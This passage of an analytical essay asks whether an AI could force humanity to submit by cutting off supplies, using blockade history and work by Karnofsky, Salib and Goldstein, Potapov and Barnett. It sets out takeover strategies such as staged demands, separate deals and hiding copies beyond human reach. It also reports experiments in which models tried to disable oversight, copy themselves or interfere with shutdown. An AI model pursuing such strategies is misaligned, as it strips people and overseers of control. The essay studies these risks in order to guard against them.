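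People might obey such an AI to get their supplies back, or the cut-off might leave them too weak for their obedience to matter. The history of blockades and sanctions is mostly evidence about the first possibility, and even near-total cut-offs have often failed to make people obey.

### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

The best-known arguments that AI could take over the world rely on much more than cutting off supplies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let whoever has it dominate the world. He imagined an AI gaining this advantage by improving its own design, hacking computers, manipulating people, making money and inventing weapons.

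Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could also defeat humanity through sheer numbers. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely will take far more computing power to train than to run. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal in number to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more computers and recruit human allies.

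The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites the book as a description of a quick catastrophe caused by a "rogue AI".

A team at RAND, an American research institute, was more doubtful when it studied whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are so adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet that this would be very hard, though not impossible.

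The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a conqueror rarely needs to kill everyone, only to show enough strength and disable enough of the resistance. The group's example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. This argument is closer than the others to the claim that limited harm could make humanity submit.

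The group is right that RAND's result is little evidence about disempowerment, since an AI could take control and leave most people alive. But the bombing of Rotterdam is weak evidence that harm alone is enough to compel submission. German troops had already overrun much of the Netherlands, so the bombing hastened a military defeat. The Dutch also had good reason to think that surrender would stop the bombing, and their government carried on the war from London.

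### How much tighter the cut-off could be

Goods often got through past cut-offs because whoever imposed them couldn't watch everything or didn't want to. Soviet guards couldn't search everyone who crossed Berlin, and some Arab oil exporters hardly tried to enforce their embargo. An AI with access to payments, shipping records and cameras could track far more goods than any government has, and it would not get tired or take bribes. In a dispute between an AI and all of humanity, there would also be no neutral countries to sell the target what it lacked.

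If AIs had conflicting goals, some might help people get round the cut-off, as neutrals have helped blockaded countries. Karnofsky's scenario instead assumes that AIs around the world coordinate against people, in which case spreading AI among many companies and governments would give little protection. The AI in control would rely on reluctant human helpers for as long as people drove its lorries, guarded its warehouses and repaired its power lines.

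Surveillance does less to stop substitution. A large city without deliveries can't feed itself for long, but a farming district can eat its own crops unless someone uses local force to destroy or seize them. People can also save what they have for the uses that matter most. An AI could therefore greatly reduce the share of the loss that its target can offset, but probably not to zero.

Speed would help an AI more than it has helped states. The pressure on Britain in 1956 and on carmakers in 2025 worked because it took effect within weeks, before substitutes could arrive. An AI might act within hours, especially if it withheld its own work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) finds that power over a chokepoint depends on the cost of switching, the stocks people hold, and how long it takes to approve a replacement and build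 new capacity. A hospital or bank that has handed its work to an AI may be vulnerable on all of these counts, because nobody can stockpile a service and the staff who once did the work may have left.

Governments may also struggle to tell how exposed they are. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a state can keep its formal authority over health care or policing while lacking the technical ability to check the systems it uses there. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that American AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. This currently gives them a commercial reason not to withdraw their services. An AI acting for itself would need that income only while it had to buy power and equipment.

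But harm can also come too fast to be useful as a threat. If most of the damage is done before anyone can respond, yielding prevents very little, so people have less reason to yield. A sudden, irreversible blow might disable people, but it would be a poor way to bargain with them, so Schelling's advice to hold the power to hurt in reserve applies to an AI as much as to a navy.

Closing several supplies at once would probably increase the harm more than anything else, because substitutes usually depend on other supplies. Germany replaced Chilean nitrate during the First World War because it still had coal, factories and chemists, and the Berlin airlift needed fuel, aircraft and bases outside the blockade. A household that loses mains electricity can run a generator, but not if fuel deliveries have stopped too. The combined loss can therefore be much larger than the sum of the separate losses.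 A widely used AI might be able to interrupt power, payments and transport together, which few states have been able to do to a large opponent. Still, when Japan lost access to oil, dollars and most of its trade within weeks in 1941, it went to war rather than submit.

### What the AI would still need from people

An AI that stopped the electricity supply or the world's shipping would also cut itself off. It runs on chips in data centres, which need power, cooling and repairs. New chips depend on a long chain of specialised firms that cannot do each other's jobs. The Dutch company ASML has a unique position in making the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory used with them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* calls the result "asymmetric interdependence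 rather than national or corporate self-sufficiency". *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that even the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, depend on foreign suppliers for some of these steps.

An AI could not easily build a replacement for the chip industry. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes chip-making as among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and says that new manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature. A more capable AI might shorten that time, but it would still need factories, pure materials and machines or people to run them. If its cut-off wrecked the economy that makes chips, it would have to rely on existing chips.

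An AI might withstand the blowback from its own blockade for quite a while, because it needs far less to survive than to grow. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. A small stock of chips and a private power supply could therefore keep a copy running through a long disruption. Operating mines, factories and an army of robots would take vastly more computing power, so the blowback would mainly limit the AI's ability to expand.

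The need for people may also shrink as automation spreads. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which income from machines and AI labour can pay for all further automation, without savings from human wages. An economy stays past that point only if each advance in automation generates enough new saving to cover the extra investment it requires. An economy could meet this financial condition while people still did some essential jobs. An AI that cut people off from supplies would be safe from the effects only once machines could do those jobs too, including repairing other machines.

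In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) expects this dependence to fall in stages and argues that the dependence affects when an AI would have reason to fight. He starts from Saklakov's model, in which an AI can either live with a recurring risk that people will shut it down or accept a one-time loss by confronting them to remove that risk.

Suppose each year of operation is worth 1 to the AI, and it values each later year 1 percent less than the one before. Its future would be worth 100 if nobody could ever shut it down, but only about 50 if it faced a 1 percent risk of shutdown every year. Confrontation that removed this risk would be worthwhile if the AI lost less than about 50 in the fight. It could easily lose more than that if the fight cut it off from power, spare parts and new chips, so a patient AI would do better to cooperate while it depended on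 people.

Potapov's solution is for machines to build their own industry away from Earth, perhaps on Mars, over several decades or a century. This is speculative, and he does not claim that it would make an AI benevolent. His argument also implies that an AI becoming independent on Earth would have less to lose from confrontation each year, so its good behaviour while it needs people would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

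### Why a stronger AI would be harder to trust

An AI that didn't depend on people could keep up a cut-off for longer, but its promises would be harder to believe. People would know that it didn't need their work and so lacked that reason to restore their supplies once they obeyed. Cebul and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey about China.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use a simple game to examine the problem of trust between people and AIs. Each side can either attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 against 3,000, or 1,000 against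 nothing), so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

Only the order of the numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other versions of the game would make peace easier. They also observe that the law cannot deter an AI that already expects people to destroy it, since no penalty could leave it worse off. Likewise, if people expect an AI to disempower them whatever they do, a threat gives them no reason to obey.

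One proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that each side can gain from a long series of small trades. A party that cheated once would lose all the later gains. This might build trust with an AI of roughly human ability that still wanted something from people. It would do less to reassure people about an AI strong enough to take everything at once.

The decision rule shows how much distrust can offset. The table works out the pressure on the target, a × L × (1 − s) × T, for the leaky cut-off from the first section and for three that an AI might impose:

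| Situation | Monthly loss (L) | Share offset (s) | Months (T) | Chance that yielding ends the harm (a) | Pressure to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky cut-off by a state | 10 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Nearly complete cut-off by a distrusted AI | 10 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.1 | 10.8 |
| The same AI doing four times the harm | 40 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.1 | 43.2 |
| Nearly complete cut-off by an AI people half trust | 10 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.5 | 54 |

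The distrusted AI causes more than twice the loss that the state does but puts less than half as much pressure on its target. With a stake of 30, the target holds out. If the AI quadrupled the harm by closing several supplies at once, the target would give up a stake of 30, but not one of 200, which is closer to what permanent submission would mean. An AI that suffered no blowback could also wait. If the target expected the original cut-off to last 34 months, the pressure would just pass 30, provided its trust had not fallen further.

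These values are guesses, and an AI able to cause enough harm could make up for very low trust, but only up to a point, because people can't lose more than everything. Suppose they think living permanently under the AI's control would be half as bad as death. A threat to kill them all would then make them obey only if they thought obedience had a better than even chance of saving them. If they think submission would be only a tenth as bad as death, any chance above one in ten would be enough. Frightened people may well accept poor odds, so distrust makes submission less likely but doesn't rule it out.

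### Small demands and separate deals

An AI could demand submission in stages. Even the distrusted AI, with a pressure of 10.8, could win a concession worth 10. If complete submission is worth 200, it could make twenty demands of 10, one at a time. This approach looks more dangerous than an ultimatum because modest demands have historically succeeded far more often than ambitious ones. Some concessions, such as giving the AI control of another power network, would also make the next demand harder to refuse.

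Targets can learn that concessions bring further demands. In 1974 the Dutch foreign minister refused to make even a statement because he expected more demands to follow. In the rule, each new demand after a concession lowers *a*. If *a* fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the pressure would drop to 5.4, and a demand worth 10 would fail. An AI would therefore have to restore supplies reliably between demands, or keep people from realising that the demands were connected.

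An AI's skill with people could make the most difference here. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit allies through deception, threats and promises of better treatment under AI rule. Vermeer's team likewise thinks an AI would need to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it. AIs already have some of these skills. Salib and Goldstein describe CICERO, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average person, partly by forming alliances that it later breaks.

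The Arab oil exporters divided Western Europe in 1973 by calling some countries friendly and others hostile, and the Netherlands' partners then refused to share their oil with it. An AI could make a different offer to every government, company or official, and humanity has no common government that could refuse on everyone's behalf. But under separate deals, anyone whose supplies the AI restores can pass some of them on to those still cut off, much as the embargo on the Dutch was awkward to enforce because Rotterdam was also a port for neighbouring countries. People who compare their offers may also discover that the AI has lied to some of them, and then trust it less.

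### An AI that needs no one's obedience

The strongest reply to all this is that an AI able to do without people would not need to coerce them. Japan's refusal in 1941 mattered because the United States wanted Japan to withdraw its own army from China, and Iraq's mattered because the Security Council wanted Iraq to show its weapons to inspectors. An AI that could run power stations, mines and factories with its own machines would not need anyone's agreement or cooperation. It could take what it wanted by brute force, so the long record of failed coercion would be little reassurance.

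Salib and Goldstein put systems that could reliably overpower humanity in a separate "high-power" category and accept that these might need nothing from people. Past blockades give this point some support, since they helped to defeat Biafra and Germany without making either give in. A cut-off by an AI that could also fight could leave people less able to resist, even if none of them agreed to anything.

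Salib and Goldstein also argue that even a very capable AI might find people useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI could do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person could do only one repair. If ten people each spent an hour on repairs, the AI could spend its hour on research, and it would gain by giving them anything worth less than 100 units in return. But the AI would gain nothing by keeping people if the land and energy they use, and the risk that they might turn against it, outweighed the value of their repairs.

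People could also lose control without any cut-off or attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment". People influence governments and companies directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because these institutions can't function without human work. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them, even if nobody intended that result.

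*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that the need for productive workers has protected people, but finds a gradual loss of control much less worrying than an AI that deliberately seeks power. It also argues that the gradual scenarios still depend on AI having goals its makers did not intend. Past blockades can't settle that disagreement, because in a gradual loss of control nobody makes a demand that people could refuse.

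### People's access to the machines

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the physical systems needed to carry it out, could persuade people to help and hide it, and could keep running without human support. The team thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. Taking control would be easier than killing everyone, because the AI would not have to hunt down isolated survivors. But to keep control by force alone, it would still need physical power and machines that could maintain themselves.

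Salib and Goldstein class today's AIs as low-power systems, which people can reliably control and switch off. Their example is GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, so this is poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026. They also describe experiments in which some versions of Claude and GPT-4 tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers after researchers told them that systems with different goals would replace them. Potapov cites a study in which leading models occasionally interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Barnett writes that companies are racing to automate AI research, which could shorten the time people have to respond.

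For now, people can find and reach most of the machines that AI runs on. Barnett reports that a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that data centres have addresses that drones can hit, and the war with Iran has shown how exposed they are. In early March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Iran struck Amazon's sites several times, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that repairs would take months.

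On 30 November Iran threatened to do this on a larger scale. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026), a Newsweek report, quotes Mohsen Rezaei telling CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet". He said Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking data centres linked to American companies in the Middle East, and would do so if the White House ordered new strikes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* adds that he meant AI data centres still under construction.

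Rezaei had reason to exaggerate. The disruption in March was local and limited, partly because cloud companies design their services so that other sites can take over when one fails. An attack on unfinished buildings would destroy investment and future capacity, but it would not stop AI services that run elsewhere. The threat is better evidence of what Iran can reach than of how much damage it could do. Even a country blockaded by a far stronger opponent can reach equipment that the opponent's AI industry depends on.

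People in a conflict with an AI would have easier options than drones. They could cut the power to a data centre, shut its network links or stop delivering chips, all without the AI's consent. People would hold chokepoints too, and could use them for brute force as well as bargaining.

Karnofsky doubts that this would be enough. He accepts that people being able to unplug the servers would make things harder for hostile AIs, but expects the AIs to look for computers that people can't reach. Human allies could own the property for them, or the AIs could appear to do a company's work while using its servers for their own purposes. An AI that had gathered enough weapons and supporters might also deter an attack, as some small countries do.

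Copying makes the problem worse. The leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett writes that nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, and that even shutting down the internet might not stop a dangerous model that could copy itself and adapt. Controlling the machines therefore does more to limit an AI's computing power than to prevent some copy from surviving. Limiting computing power is still valuable, because a copy hidden on a few chips could not run the world's factories or closely watch billions of people. But it might recover if people stopped looking for it.

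If hospitals, banks and power companies ran on the same data centres, using that access to shut the centres down would cut people off from essential services, and a government might hesitate until it was too late. Barnett expects restraining AI to become more damaging as societies come to depend on it. He recommends tracking AI chips, keeping them in large data centres that governments can monitor, and keeping chip production concentrated, because chips that had spread widely could be impossible to recover. He also warns that nobody knows how to recognise in advance the point after which people could no longer restrain AI.
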